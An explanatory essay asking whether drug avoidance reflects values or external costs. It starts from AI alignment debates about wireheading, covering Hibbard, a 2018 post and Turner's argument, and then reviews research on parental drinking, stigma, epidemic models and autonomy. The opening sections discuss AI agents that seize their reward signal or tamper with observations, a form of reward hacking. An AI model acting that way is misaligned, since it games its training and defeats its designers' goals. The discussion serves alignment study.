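# Why values and external costs are hard to separate as explanations of drug avoidance

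## What is the dispute about why people avoid drugs?

Most people never try heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine, although these drugs can produce intense pleasure and a determined buyer can usually find them. There are two common explanations. Suppose a friend offers a woman heroin at a party and she quickly refuses. She may refuse because using heroin would clash with what she cares about, such as her children or keeping a clear head. Or she may refuse because of the consequences she expects. The police might arrest her, her family might find out, the dose might be contaminated, and she could end up addicted and broke.

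According to the *value explanation*, people avoid drugs because drug use conflicts with what they care about, and they would still avoid them if the penalties were gone. According to the *cost explanation*, people avoid drugs because of consequences they expect, such as arrest, stigma, illness, addiction or expense, and more of them would use drugs if these were gone. Such consequences are external costs, in the sense that they come to the user from outside her own preferences. (Economists use the same phrase for harm to third parties, which is a different thing.)

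The two explanations make different predictions about a world where heroin is legal, cheap and pure, users can stop whenever they like, and nobody thinks less of them for using it. If the value explanation is right, the woman at the party would still turn it down, whereas the cost explanation implies that many people like her would start to accept it, at least occasionally.

Anyone who makes drug policy has reason to care which of these explanations is true. But the version of the argument discussed here comes from people who work on artificial intelligence, who set it out in 2013, 2018 and 2022. They were mainly interested in whether a machine trained with rewards would end up pursuing the rewards themselves.

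### Reward and wireheading

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent does something, and a number called the reward comes back. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely next time. For example, a designer who wants a robot to put litter in a bin might press a button that sends a reward each time litter goes in.

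Brains seem to have something comparable. According to Scientific American's *This is Your Brain on Food*, food and drugs both activate the circuitry that evolved to reward behaviour essential to survival. This circuitry does more than produce pleasure. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* distinguishes the pleasure a reward gives ("liking") from the pull it exerts ("wanting"), and links dopamine, a brain chemical that popular accounts associate with pleasure, to wanting. So a drug could in principle draw someone strongly without pleasing them much. The AI writers mostly pass over this distinction and describe heroin simply as delivering reward.

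Wireheading means obtaining the reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage. The litter robot would be wireheading if it ignored the litter and pressed the button itself. The idea goes back to an experiment James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which a rat could push a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Heroin is now the usual human equivalent. *What is wireheading*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions thought experiments in which a powerful AI whose goal is to make humans happy gives them large doses of heroin.

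AI researchers took up the example because, if heroin is like a wire to the reward centre that anybody can buy, humanity is a large test case. People know about the shortcut and mostly don't take it. The case is more informative if people are reinforcement learners. Byrnes says in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that human intelligence develops from scratch within a lifetime through a form of reinforcement learning, with evolution supplying the learning algorithm and the reward function (how closely people resemble reinforcement learners is disputed). On that view, people's reasons for abstaining matter a great deal. If they abstain because of their values, a trained machine might acquire values that stop it from pressing its own reward button. Fear of prison and hepatitis would be a less reassuring explanation, because the machine would risk neither.

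### The case for values

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau published a result showing that reinforcement-learning agents will choose to use a "delusion box", an imagined device through which an agent can raise the reward it observes. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2013) proposed defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world. Such an agent has no reason to tamper with its observations if its model predicts that doing so will leave the world unchanged.

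He then gave himself as an example, concluding that his own motives work in this way and that this is why he does not become a meth addict. According to his model of the world, addiction would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his relations with his wife and others close to him. He judges that change by the values he has now, so he counts it as a bad outcome even though he might be content once addicted.

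This evidence is one man's introspection, and it is hard to assign to either explanation. Hibbard wants to protect a set of values from addiction, which everyone counts among the costs of drugs. If methamphetamine left a user's motives unchanged, the reason he gives would no longer apply, though he might well have others.

The same thought appears in *A framework for thinking about wireheading*, a short post published on 10 July 2018 under the name theotherotheralex. It is one of 28 posts that Pace (2019) collected in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, from a day when participants in a summer programme wrote up their ideas. The writer begins by claiming that human "headwires" are not hard to find. Heroin is available on the black market and most people know that it produces a reward signal, yet most have no desire to try it. The writer supposes that, if asked why, they would say that becoming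 addicted would not help them achieve their goals.

The writer doesn't report having asked anyone. The example that follows, of spending all one's money and becoming homeless, is clearly an external cost. Poverty gets in the way of nearly any goal. Someone who stays off heroin to avoid poverty is protecting their goals, but so is someone who stays off it to avoid prison. If protecting one's goals is enough to make an explanation about values, nothing would be left for external costs to explain.

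*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, uses the example of going out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in your brain, which triggers credit assignment, the process that picks out which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were about seeing your friends, the shop being nearby and the slice in front of you. Few of them were about reward, so credit assignment strengthens your concern with friends and pizza. If you had walked in thinking about how the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, it would have strengthened that thought instead. Turner accepts that this is one path to wireheading, but he doesn't think it is the usual one.

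Then he turns to drugs. Certain theorems guarantee that, under the right conditions, a reinforcement-learning algorithm ends up with the best possible policy for its reward. Turner uses a method called value iteration to show what such a guarantee would mean for a person. The method keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries it can lead to. In its simplest form the update is

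V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a discount, a number a little below one, that makes later reward count for less. Suppose that cocaine on the far side of the world is worth 100, that it lies ten steps away, and that γ is 0.9. After enough updates the prospect of that cocaine is worth about 35 to someone sitting at home (100 × 0.9¹⁰). If nothing else on offer comes to more than 35, the policy is to leave for the airport.

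People don't work like this, which Turner attributes to the theorems' conditions failing in real life. A learner that tried every action at least once would soon die, so real learners leave most of the table blank. For example, a person who has never taken cocaine has not been shaped by its reward.

By the time people could take a drug, they already have other values. In the AI version of this argument, an agent that has learned to care about putting litter away can foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it stop caring about this, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people usually don't wirehead for the same reason, because they have learned to care about things like dogs, and these values are "opposed to the person they would become if they wirehead." His argument has the same structure as Hibbard's but adds an account of where the values come from. Turner presents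 it as his current best model, and he allows that people also have weaker, secondary values about reward itself.

### The reply from costs

A commenter under Turner's post objected to the cocaine passage and argued that some people do travel abroad for easier access to better drugs. Some become addicts, perhaps because they misjudge the long-term consequences, and others use a light or moderate amount for years. Many people abstain, but drugs carry risks of ill health, addiction and legal trouble, and a great deal of uncertainty about the outcome. The commenter thought these reasons were enough to keep fairly rational, risk-averse people away from drugs, so love of dogs isn't needed to explain why they abstain.

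The commenter then proposed delicious food as a better example of human wireheading, because it carries few of these penalties. It is legal, attracts little disapproval, and is eaten everywhere. The commenter suggested that people take the reward when it carries few penalties and refuse it when it is dangerous. Another participant pointed to fast food and obesity, called obesity a real-life case of wireheading "at least in a weak sense", and concluded that Turner had been too optimistic.

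Turner granted that food was a good point, though a weak one, and it slightly raised his estimate of the chance that an AI would care a lot about reward for its own sake. But he said that plenty of people, himself included, don't care very much about delicious food, and that the vast majority don't organise their lives around it or other sensory pleasures. Reward might be a secondary goal for them rather than their main one. The first commenter answered that getting full limits people's appetite, and that brains are also wired to pursue things other than food, such as social status.

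The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Turner makes a claim about what people's lives are mainly about. The cost explanation concerns why people say no to drugs, and it requires only that more of them would say yes if the penalties went away. Someone who would take harmless heroin about as often as she orders dessert fits Turner's claim, and she is also what the cost explanation predicts. So his answer could be entirely correct without refuting the cost explanation. One of his footnotes even supports the other side, since he expects that most people offered a choice between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza would take the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

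Still, food is a poor stand-in for heroin without the penalties. People have to eat. More importantly, there is usually little risk that a good meal will replace the eater's attachments with a craving for more meals, which is the risk Hibbard and Turner had in mind. Eating cake carries few penalties and conflicts little with what most people care about, so its popularity fits either explanation.

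A commenter on Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) also used the food example, observing that nearly everything people eat is more rewarding than food was before the twentieth century. The commenter added that drugs badly damage the user's capabilities, whereas pursuing reward would probably make an AI more capable. If people avoid drugs because of that damage, their restraint depends on a side effect of the particular shortcuts to reward available to them.

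### Where the aversion comes from

Everyone in this exchange treats values and costs as competing explanations, and the thought experiment about vanishing penalties relies on the same assumption. If the penalties disappeared overnight and the woman at the party knew it, but she still refused heroin because the idea of it repelled her, that would seem to clearly favor the value explanation.

But suppose that her uncle died of an overdose when she was nine, that her teachers warned her about heroin every year, and that everyone she knew spoke of addicts with pity or contempt. Then her repulsion may be a learned aversion, a dislike of drugs that comes from experiencing, seeing or hearing about their bad consequences. If heroin had never hurt anyone, she might not have developed this aversion and might have accepted her friend's offer. She refuses because of her values, but she may have those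 values because of the external costs of drug use.

The 2018 post came close to saying this. Its writer thought the hardest part to build would be an AI's realisation that wireheading would change what it wanted. The post notes that people have an advantage because they can learn by "observing the effects of hard drugs on their unfortunate victims", and the writer tentatively suggested placing the AI among other agents in the same situation so that it could learn from them. Turner makes a similar point in a footnote, advising parents to keep cocaine out of the crib until their children can model the consequences of addiction. A baby lacks both the values that oppose wireheading and the knowledge needed to apply them. Hibbard can predict what methamphetamine would do to his marriage, and he presumably learned much of this from what happened to people whose marriages it ruined.

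A sincere refusal does not settle what role penalties played in it, even if the person would still refuse once the penalties were gone. Almost everyone who turns down heroin today grew up where it was already illegal, disreputable and known to kill. This does not show that costs produce the aversion in most people, or even in many.

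## How can observed harm, stigma and law become a personal aversion?

The woman at the party could have developed a lasting dislike of heroin from her uncle's overdose, the warnings at school or other people's contempt for addicts. Researchers have studied several of these routes, and some of their findings don't fit this idea well. For example, children who see alcohol harm a parent usually end up drinking more than other children.

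### Children of problem drinkers

Most research on harm witnessed firsthand concerns alcohol, because problem drinkers are common enough to study in large numbers. Psychologists use the term "aversive transmission" for cases where a parent's drinking puts a child off alcohol. *The reciprocal influences of perceived risk for alcoholism and alcohol use over time* (Haller and Chassin, 2010) reported evidence of this, but also found that parental alcohol misuse mainly increased the children's drinking.

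Haugland, Holmen and colleagues (2013), in *Parental alcohol misuse and hazardous drinking among offspring*, found a similar mixture in Norway. They matched 5,032 teenagers with questionnaires their parents had filled in. Parents who answered yes to at least two of four screening questions, such as whether they had ever felt guilty about drinking, counted as misusing alcohol. Teenagers counted as high consumers if they drank more than about three quarters of others of the same age and sex. Among boys whose mothers misused alcohol, 8.6% were high consumers, compared with 20.6% of other boys. After the researchers adjusted for age, parental education and divorce, the odds of being a high consumer were about a fifth as high for boys whose mothers misused alcohol as for other boys.

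That is a big difference, but 8.6% is seven of 81 boys, and the ordinary rate would have given about 17. The team also made twenty adjusted comparisons, crossing five measures of drinking with the sex of the parent and the sex of the child. Seven were statistically significant, and the six besides this one all linked a parent's alcohol misuse to more drinking. For example, both boys and girls whose fathers misused alcohol were more likely to be high consumers. The researchers couldn't explain why only boys whose mothers misused alcohol showed the opposite pattern. They also didn't know whether a given boy lived with his mother, or whether her drinking problem was long past.

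A larger Swedish survey shows the more common result very clearly. *Perceived parental alcohol problems and drinking patterns among adolescents in Sweden* (Workie, Wahlström and colleagues, 2024) used data from 9,227 students aged roughly 15 to 18. The students answered six questions about their parents, including whether they had wished a parent would stop drinking and whether they had ever felt like hiding or emptying a parent's bottle. Students who reported one or two problems had 1.5 times the odds of having drunk alcohol in the past year compared with students who reported none, and those who reported five or six had 2.5 times the odds. The students who reported problems had noticed the harm, and many had tried to stop it, so ignorance of what alcohol does in a family can't explain their drinking.

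Still, this doesn't rule out aversive transmission. A parent with an alcohol problem may also make the child more likely to drink by passing on genes that raise the risk, supervising the child less, and making heavy drinking look normal. If one child in five swore off alcohol because of what she saw at home and the other four drank more, a survey would show that parental drinking increases children's drinking on average. So aversive transmission probably happens to some people, but the average child of a problem drinker doesn't illustrate it well.

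It is also unclear how far aversive transmission involves an aversion to alcohol itself. Haugland and colleagues, citing Haller and Chassin, suggest that these children may see themselves as at risk of alcoholism and drink less for that reason. A boy who thinks "I could end up like her" is avoiding a consequence he expects. He might like drinking very much, and drink more if a doctor could assure him that he had not inherited the problem. Another boy might feel sick at the smell of wine because of what it reminds him of, and the same assurance would do little to change that. Both would appear in the data as light drinkers.

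### The image of the crack user

With illegal drugs, many of the people a teenager sees harmed are neighbours or strangers. Crack is powder cocaine cooked with baking soda and water to make it smokable. Moore and Pacula (2021) describe in *Causes and Consequences of Illicit Drug Epidemics* how crack took hold in Miami and soon afterwards in Los Angeles and New York, and how dealers were selling it throughout the United States by the early 1990s. A hit could cost as little as five dollars and gave a high of about twenty minutes, followed by a crash and an intense urge to smoke again. Dealers moved from crack houses to street corners, where anyone living nearby could see them.

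Furst, Johnson, Dunlap and Curtis (1999) studied New York youths who had watched older users, and for whom "crack head" had become a term of contempt. *The Stigmatized Image of the "Crack Head"* argues that this image acted as a barrier to smoking cocaine.

Stigma can tie a drug to a kind of person, which a list of health risks does not do. Suppose a boy has spent years laughing at crackheads with his friends. If he smoked crack, they would laugh at him, which is an external cost. But by now he shares their contempt, so he would probably feel some of it towards himself even if nobody ever found out.

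Research of this kind can't show how many of these young people would have smoked crack if its users had a better image, because someone who was never tempted can use the insult as readily as someone who was. The contempt may also not extend to powder cocaine. It contains the same drug, but a well-dressed person snorting it at a party looks nothing like the crack user on the corner, so a boy who despises crack users may not feel the same way about people who use powder.

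### The ban as evidence

A law can keep people off a drug by threatening to punish them, but it can also affect what they believe about the drug. Kvillemo, Strandberg and Gripenberg (2022), in *Attitudes to Cannabis Use and Public Prevention Information Among Young Adults*, interviewed 32 people aged 18 to 29 in the Stockholm region. Sweden criminalises both using and possessing cannabis, and most of the informants gave the law as a prominent reason to abstain. Penalties were part of the reason, but informants also took the ban as a signal that cannabis is unhealthy and dangerous. One 21-year-old man reasoned that it was probably illegal because people easily get caught up in it.

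His inference is reasonable if he thinks legislators know more about cannabis than he does. It also means that the law could keep affecting him when there is no chance of arrest. On holiday in a country where cannabis is legal, he might decide that the foreign legislators knew better, but he might also still believe what he had inferred from the Swedish ban. If that belief became a settled distaste, he could eventually forget that it came from the law.

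The interviews also suggest how this process can fail. About two thirds of the informants had tried cannabis. That share is little guide to Swedes in general, because the researchers deliberately recruited users, but it does show that a ban is not enough to convince everybody. Some informants remembered school lessons as exaggerated "horror scenarios" and discounted them. A 29-year-old man thought that a state with zero tolerance for drugs would find it hard to seem credible on the subject. Informants also learned from friends, whose experiences could make drugs seem more or less harmful. One woman said she refrained partly because many of her friends had died from drug abuse. A 20-year-old man knew people who smoked every week and got top grades.

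So a ban is probably most effective at creating an aversion in people who trust the authorities and don't know any contented users. Far fewer people have a friend who takes heroin every week and does well at school than have a friend who does the same with cannabis. I would therefore expect a ban to have a stronger effect on aversion to heroin, but the Swedish interviews were not about heroin.

### From outside pressure to one's own rule

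A belief that a drug is dangerous becomes an aversion only through internalization, in which people come to hold as their own a rule they first followed because of outside pressure. One of the Swedish abstainers may be an example. She said her family had not talked much about drugs, but using them had always been a "big no no". At 23 she had reasons of her own, and said that drugs were not the right way to escape one's problems. The family rule may have come first and her reasons later, or she might have reached the same view in any family.

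The psychologist Paul Rozin used the term "moralization" for the process by which a preference becomes a value, in a person or a whole culture. His best-known American example is smoking, which he and Singh examined in *The Moralization of Cigarette Smoking in the United States* (1999). For much of the twentieth century, Americans who disliked cigarettes mostly treated this as a matter of taste. Evidence then emerged that smoking causes cancer, and later that smoke harms other people in the room. Many non-smokers now find smoking disgusting and think less of smokers. Rozin and Singh surveyed students, parents and grandparents and found that moral objections to smoking went together with disgust.

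This matters for the argument about drugs because disgust can persist and spread without the facts that started it. Someone who finds ashtrays revolting still does after hearing that the ash is harmless. Rozin also thought that parents pass on moralized attitudes more effectively than preferences. If so, evidence about lung cancer can start an aversion that children then acquire without knowing the evidence. But a survey of attitudes at one time can't establish that a particular person learned the health evidence before feeling the disgust. Someone who already found smoke disgusting would have been quick to believe that it was harmful.

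In an earlier experiment, reported in *Compliance, Identification, and Internalization* (1958), Herbert Kelman tested what happens to an opinion when the pressure behind it goes away. Shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled on school segregation in 1954, Black college students listened to a recorded talk arguing that some Black colleges should remain all-Black whatever the court decided. Most of them were inclined to disagree. Depending on the version, the speaker appeared to be a man who controlled the college's funding, someone the students would like to be associated with, or an expert. The students then gave their opinions on a signed form that the speaker would see, on an anonymous form straight afterwards, and on another anonymous form a week or more later in a different setting.

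Students who had heard the powerful speaker tended to agree with him only on the signed form, which Kelman called compliance. Those who had heard the attractive speaker still agreed on the first anonymous form, but the effect faded once the speaker was no longer on their minds. Kelman called this identification, which lasts as long as the relationship matters to the person. Agreement with the expert tended to last until the end of the study. Kelman called this internalization, meaning that people adopt a view because it fits with values they already hold.

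A teenager who refuses drugs because her father might find out is complying. If she refuses in order to be like the older girls on her swimming team, she is identifying, and she may lose interest in the rule when she leaves the team. If she has come to think that drugs would spoil things she cares about, she doesn't need anyone watching her to refuse them. Kelman measured opinions on a single question over a week or two, which is very different from a childhood of warnings about heroin. Even so, the source of the pressure can affect how long an opinion lasts after the pressure ends. Police and angry parents resemble the man with the funding, so Kelman's results suggest that they are less likely than a trusted doctor to produce a lasting aversion.

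Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, adds a distinction that Kelman's experiment leaves out. People can take a rule in without agreeing with it. They then enforce it on themselves with guilt and shame, much as a parent once enforced it from outside. Deci and Ryan call this introjection, and they contrast it with identified or integrated motivation, where the person endorses the reason for the rule and sees it as part of who she is. (Their "identified" means roughly the opposite of Kelman's "identification", which can be confusing.)

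Suppose two women turn down heroin in a world where it has become legal, safe and respectable. The first would feel dirty if she took it, though she can't say what would be wrong with it and rather wishes she could try it. The second wants to be clear-headed for her children and is glad she feels no desire for it. Neither faces an external penalty, so the thought experiment of removing penalties would put them in the same group. But the first woman is still avoiding an unpleasant feeling, her own guilt, and a few conversations with a persuasive friend might rid her of it. Whether either woman's aversion counts as a value is a separate question.

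In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and Leone (1994) tried to produce both kinds of motivation in the laboratory. They gave students the dull task of pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a computer screen. The experimenters varied whether they gave a reason for the task, acknowledged that it was boring, and avoided words like "should". They then left the students alone to see who would carry on. Among students who had received at least two of these supports, those who carried on tended to say that the task was worthwhile and that they felt free. With fewer supports, some students still carried on, but persistence no longer went with these feelings, which Deci and his colleagues took as a sign of introjection. Pressing a key is very different from refusing heroin, but the result fits the Swedish informants' wish for drug education that gave accurate facts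 without moralizing.

### When heavy users put others off

If seeing the damage puts people off, fewer people should start using a drug once its damage is easy to see. The historian David Musto proposed that drug epidemics end this way. In *A dynamic model of drug initiation*, Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues (1999) built his idea into a mathematical model of cocaine use in the United States.

The model has two groups of users. Heavy users take cocaine at least weekly, and light users have taken it in the past year but less often. Each year, fixed proportions of light users quit or become heavy users, and a fixed proportion of heavy users quit. Behrens and Tragler (2001), in a review of the model and its successors, explain its assumptions about how people start. Light users recruit newcomers, often friends or siblings, because many of them hold down jobs and show no obvious ill effects.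 Heavy users recruit nobody and give the drug a bad name. The drug's reputation depends on the number of heavy users relative to light users, since a few people whose lives are ruined may go unnoticed among many who seem happy with the drug. A small number of people also start on their own initiative.

A short formula with these properties is

I = τ + sL · e^(−qH/L)

where I is the number of people who start in a year, L is the number of light users and H the number of heavy users. The symbol τ stands for the people who start without encouragement from a user, and s is the number of newcomers each light user would bring in per year if the drug had a spotless reputation. The strength of the deterrent is q, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When there are no heavy users, the last factor equals 1 and deters nobody. As H grows relative to L, it shrinks towards zero.

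For illustration, let τ be 50,000, s be 0.6 and q be 7. Suppose that early in an epidemic there are 5 million light users and 250,000 heavy ones, so H/L is 0.05. The deterrent factor is then e^(−0.35), or about 0.70, and the number of new users is 50,000 + 0.6 × 5,000,000 × 0.70, or about 2.2 million. Suppose that some years later there are still 5 million light users, but heavy users have increased to 2 million. Now H/L is 0.4, the deterrent factor is about 0.06, and only about 230,000 people start. The number of potential recruiters is the same, but recruitment has fallen by nearly nine tenths because the drug looks much worse.

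People have to be light users before they become heavy ones, so a new drug at first has plenty of users and few visible victims. If doctors in the second example cured a million of the 2 million heavy users, H/L would fall to 0.2 and the number of new users would rise to about 790,000, more than three times the previous number. Behrens and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of heavy users early in an epidemic can backfire, because it hides the risks from people who have not started yet.

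The model is weaker evidence that people learn from heavy users than it may seem. The researchers tried about 60 formulas for initiation and chose one of the five that best matched data from 1970 to 1991, but all 60 assumed that heavy users deter others from starting. The good fit shows that this assumption is compatible with the history of cocaine, but not that a model without it would have fit worse. *A comparison of heroin epidemic models* (2015) describes a heroin model that also assumes heavy users put others off.

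There is some independent evidence, though, because the average age of users should rise if fewer young people are starting. Moore and Pacula found that the average age of Americans entering treatment for cocaine rose by about 0.6 years per calendar year between 1992 and 2002. It would rise by a full year each year if the same group grew older and nobody joined it, so a rise of 0.6 suggests that newcomers had become scarce. The average age of people entering treatment for alcohol and other drugs did not change. A study of heroin in Chicago after the Second World War similarly found that the original users kept getting arrested as they aged and few adolescents took their place.

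Higher prices and tougher policing, which could also keep newcomers away, look like weak explanations in the case of cocaine. Its price per pure gram had been falling since 1981, and Moore and Pacula found little evidence that law enforcement did much to reduce crack use in the 1990s, though they say there is little definitive evidence on why drug epidemics end. Visible harm also doesn't deter everyone. When fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, began turning up in American heroin, users were nervous about it at first, but then some appeared to seek it out. These users were already taking opioids, so their behavior doesn't directly show what deters people who have never started.

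### Generational forgetting

In the original model, a heavy user who dies or recovers immediately stops deterring anyone. This is unrealistic, since the woman at the party still remembers her uncle. Later versions added a memory of past heavy users that fades with time. Behrens and Tragler report that this removed most of the perverse result about treatment, provided society keeps the memory alive. A further version counted the years people had spent in heavy use, on the grounds that ten years of addiction leave a stronger impression than one day.

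A drug can also become popular again when memories of its harm fade. Lloyd Johnston, who led Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American teenagers, called this generational forgetting. Points' *Generational forgetting* recounts his view that young people have no memory of the damage done by earlier epidemics, so they have to learn the harsh lessons for themselves. The survey team saw signs of this with LSD. In a passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Generational Forgetting*, they noted that 13- and 14-year-olds had come to see the drug as less risky and that more of them had never heard of it. They thought this left room for a revival if supplies returned.

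In 1884 Sigmund Freud praised cocaine's euphoria and wrote that it left no compulsive desire for more. By 1910 President Taft was calling it "more appalling in its effects than any other habit-forming drug" in the country. Use then declined and reached a second peak around 1980, when few people had any personal memory of the first. *Why present-oriented societies undergo cycles of drug epidemics* (Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues, 2002) showed that a model with a fading memory can generate cycles of this kind. *High and Low Frequency Oscillations in Drug Epidemics* (Caulkins, Gragnani and colleagues, 2005) added people who try the drug, dislike it and quit. With small changes to its parameters, this model produced cycles about as long as the gap between the two American peaks. However, the settings that best matched recent data gave one peak followed by a decline to a steady level, so the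 long cycle is possible in the model but not required by the data. Changes in price and supply could also explain the two peaks. Federal law restricted cocaine in 1914, and historians think the higher price did much to end the first epidemic. In the 1970s Colombian cartels began supplying the drug on a large scale.

Cocaine was as addictive in 1975 as in 1905, and it was illegal in 1975, but people had stopped seeing the consequences and more of them used it. If forgetting did play a part, avoidance seems to depend partly on seeing the consequences firsthand or learning about them from people who remember, and the existence of the risks is not enough. We would expect this if many people's aversion is learned.

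Forgetting has limits as an explanation. According to government survey data that Moore and Pacula cite, 12.2 million Americans, or about one in twenty, used cocaine in 1985. The great majority did not use it that year, even close to the height of the epidemic, so forgetting can only have changed the behaviour of a minority. Low use also doesn't always lead quickly to a revival. American teenagers' use of most drugs fell sharply between 2020 and 2021, and NIH's *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens* (2025) reported that it was still near that low four years later. But four years is short compared with the seventy years between the cocaine peaks, and adults' overdose deaths have given these teenagers plenty of warning.

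The surveys and models also don't show what people learn when they see a drug's victims. In the American surveys, use tends to fall when teenagers see a drug as riskier and disapprove of it more, and the two attitudes tend to move together. One teenager may have concluded that crack would probably ruin his health, while his sister can't stand the thought of it. In the formula above, both are people who did not start. The difference would matter if somebody invented a harmless version of crack, because he would have lost his reason for refusing it, while she might still refuse to consider it.

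## Is an aversion learned from costs still a value?

The sister who can't stand the thought of crack might refuse even a harmless version of it, which makes her aversion look like a value. But if she learned her disgust from what crack did to her neighbours, she is arguably still responding to costs years later. That depends on what makes an aversion a value.

One possible criterion for counting an aversion as a value is origin, meaning that penalties did not produce it. Another is persistence, meaning that the aversion would remain if the penalties went away. The last is endorsement, meaning that the person would stand by the aversion after thinking it over.

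These can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Ruth is 45. Her father, who died years ago, drank, shouted at her and lost two jobs. Nobody would think less of her for drinking, and she doesn't believe an occasional glass of wine would hurt her. She still turns wine down because the smell makes her tense. She finds this rather silly and wishes she could enjoy wine with her friends.

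Ruth's aversion to wine fails the origin test because it came from her father's drinking. It passes the persistence test, since she still refuses wine when nothing bad would follow, but it fails the endorsement test because she isn't glad to dislike wine. Her brother Tom loves the smell of wine but has decided that nobody with their family history should risk drinking it. He fully endorses his abstinence, but he would drink wine if a doctor could rule out the risk.

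Ruth fits only half of the value explanation. She keeps avoiding wine even when drinking it would bring no penalty, but nothing she cares about gives her a reason to avoid it.

### Motives that outlive their causes

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Gordon Allport (1937) argued against judging motives by their origin. Many psychologists of his day traced every adult motive to a few instincts that all people share. Allport thought adult motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent of them, so any remaining tie is "historical, not functional". He called this functional autonomy. For example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker.

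Another of his examples is closer to the case of drugs. A young mother doesn't want her baby and looks after it only because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism. With practice she comes to love the child. Years later he is a criminal who drains her money, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, but she sticks by him. Her devotion began with fear, but it would be strange to deny on that ground that she values her son.

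However, Allport used the same principle to explain things that nobody would call values. He describes an experiment in which a researcher irritated rats' ears with a chemical. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears very often, although a microscope showed no irritation. Allport also applied the principle to the prisoner who comes to love his shackles, and to phobias. He mentions a writer who traced his intense phobia to a locomotive that had frightened him as a child, but was just as afraid after making the connection. The woman at the party could resemble the mother or the man with the phobia, and we can't tell which from her persistent refusal of heroin.

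An aversion's origin is no better as a criterion for whether it is a value. All values have causes, and unpleasant experience is a common one. If a man hates dishonesty because a swindler ruined his parents, honesty is still one of his values. Costs can also be evidence. The niece learned something true about heroin from her uncle's overdose, but she would learn very little about whistling from being fined for it. If chemists later made heroin harmless, her aversion would be out of date, but she would not have been foolish to acquire it.

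### Suspect histories

Some ways of acquiring a preference do seem to count against it. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the story against utilitarians who judge policies by how far they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being denied the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, this happens without the person noticing and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

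A student athlete who would like to try ecstasy, but whose team tests for it, might come to find people on ecstasy ridiculous. The feeling may be sincere, but he would have reason to distrust it if he knew it had started with the tests. A smoker who trains himself to find cigarettes disgusting is also responding to costs, but he sets out to change his own desires. Elster called this character planning and distinguished it from cases like the athlete's.

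The fable of the fox and the grapes probably fits only a minority of people who avoid heroin, because the fox starts out wanting the grapes. Most abstainers don't remember wanting heroin and then talking themselves out of it.

Historical accounts of autonomy, or self-government, offer a more general test. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman argues that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would lead her to disavow it. He imagines a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If this discovery would lead her to reject her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt. Someone else may think his upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave him. Christman's test concerns how he feels about the trait in light of its history, so he needn't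 approve of the history itself.

Christman had earlier proposed a slightly different test, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. It depends on whether the person resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted had she paid attention to it. A boy whose parents bullied him into avoiding drugs might resist at the time but be glad of the result at forty. His aversion would pass Christman's later test and fail the earlier one.

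On the later test, the woman at the party probably has no reason to disavow her aversion. She knows about her uncle and may think his death taught her something important. A man whose horror of cannabis came from a school film might disavow it if he found out the film-makers had invented the story. Costs, or claims about costs, produced both aversions, but they differ in whether the person could learn the aversion's history and still accept it.

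Christman's test is also fairly lenient. A person doesn't have to embrace a trait wholeheartedly, as long as she isn't alienated from it. By alienation, Christman means wanting to reject the trait and resist its effects. Ruth merely finds her dislike of wine silly, so she might pass this test but fail a stricter one. She might also accept the dislike but object to how often it makes her leave parties early. *Beyond History*, a paper on the ongoing aspects of autonomy, discusses Mele's point that people can be autonomous in how they acquired an attitude without being autonomous in keeping it or in how it influences what they do.

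### Wanting to be averse

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea of endorsement its best-known form in 1971. People have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. In his example, an unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt thought the addict could meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug was not his own. Ruth is in a similar position, but with an aversion instead of a craving, so on this view her aversion is not fully hers.

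Joshua Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, questions whether people see the addict's craving as foreign to her because she rejects it. In his reversed case, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could join her friends, who all use it. She rejects her aversion just as the addict rejects her craving, yet people tend to see the aversion as part of her true self. Knobe explains that people assume a person's true self draws her towards what is good, and they think avoiding heroin is good. He also describes a student who longs to study one subject but believes on reflection that she should study another. Here there is no obvious right answer, and most people see the longing as part of her true self.

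These findings concern how people ordinarily judge such cases, so Frankfurt could reply that people judge them badly. But they suggest some caution in judging cases that involve heroin. Anyone who thinks heroin is terrible will be inclined to see a refusal as expressing what the person really cares about, whatever produced it. A man who has refused aubergine ever since it made him sick at school also has an aversion learned from costs, but hardly anyone would call it one of his values.

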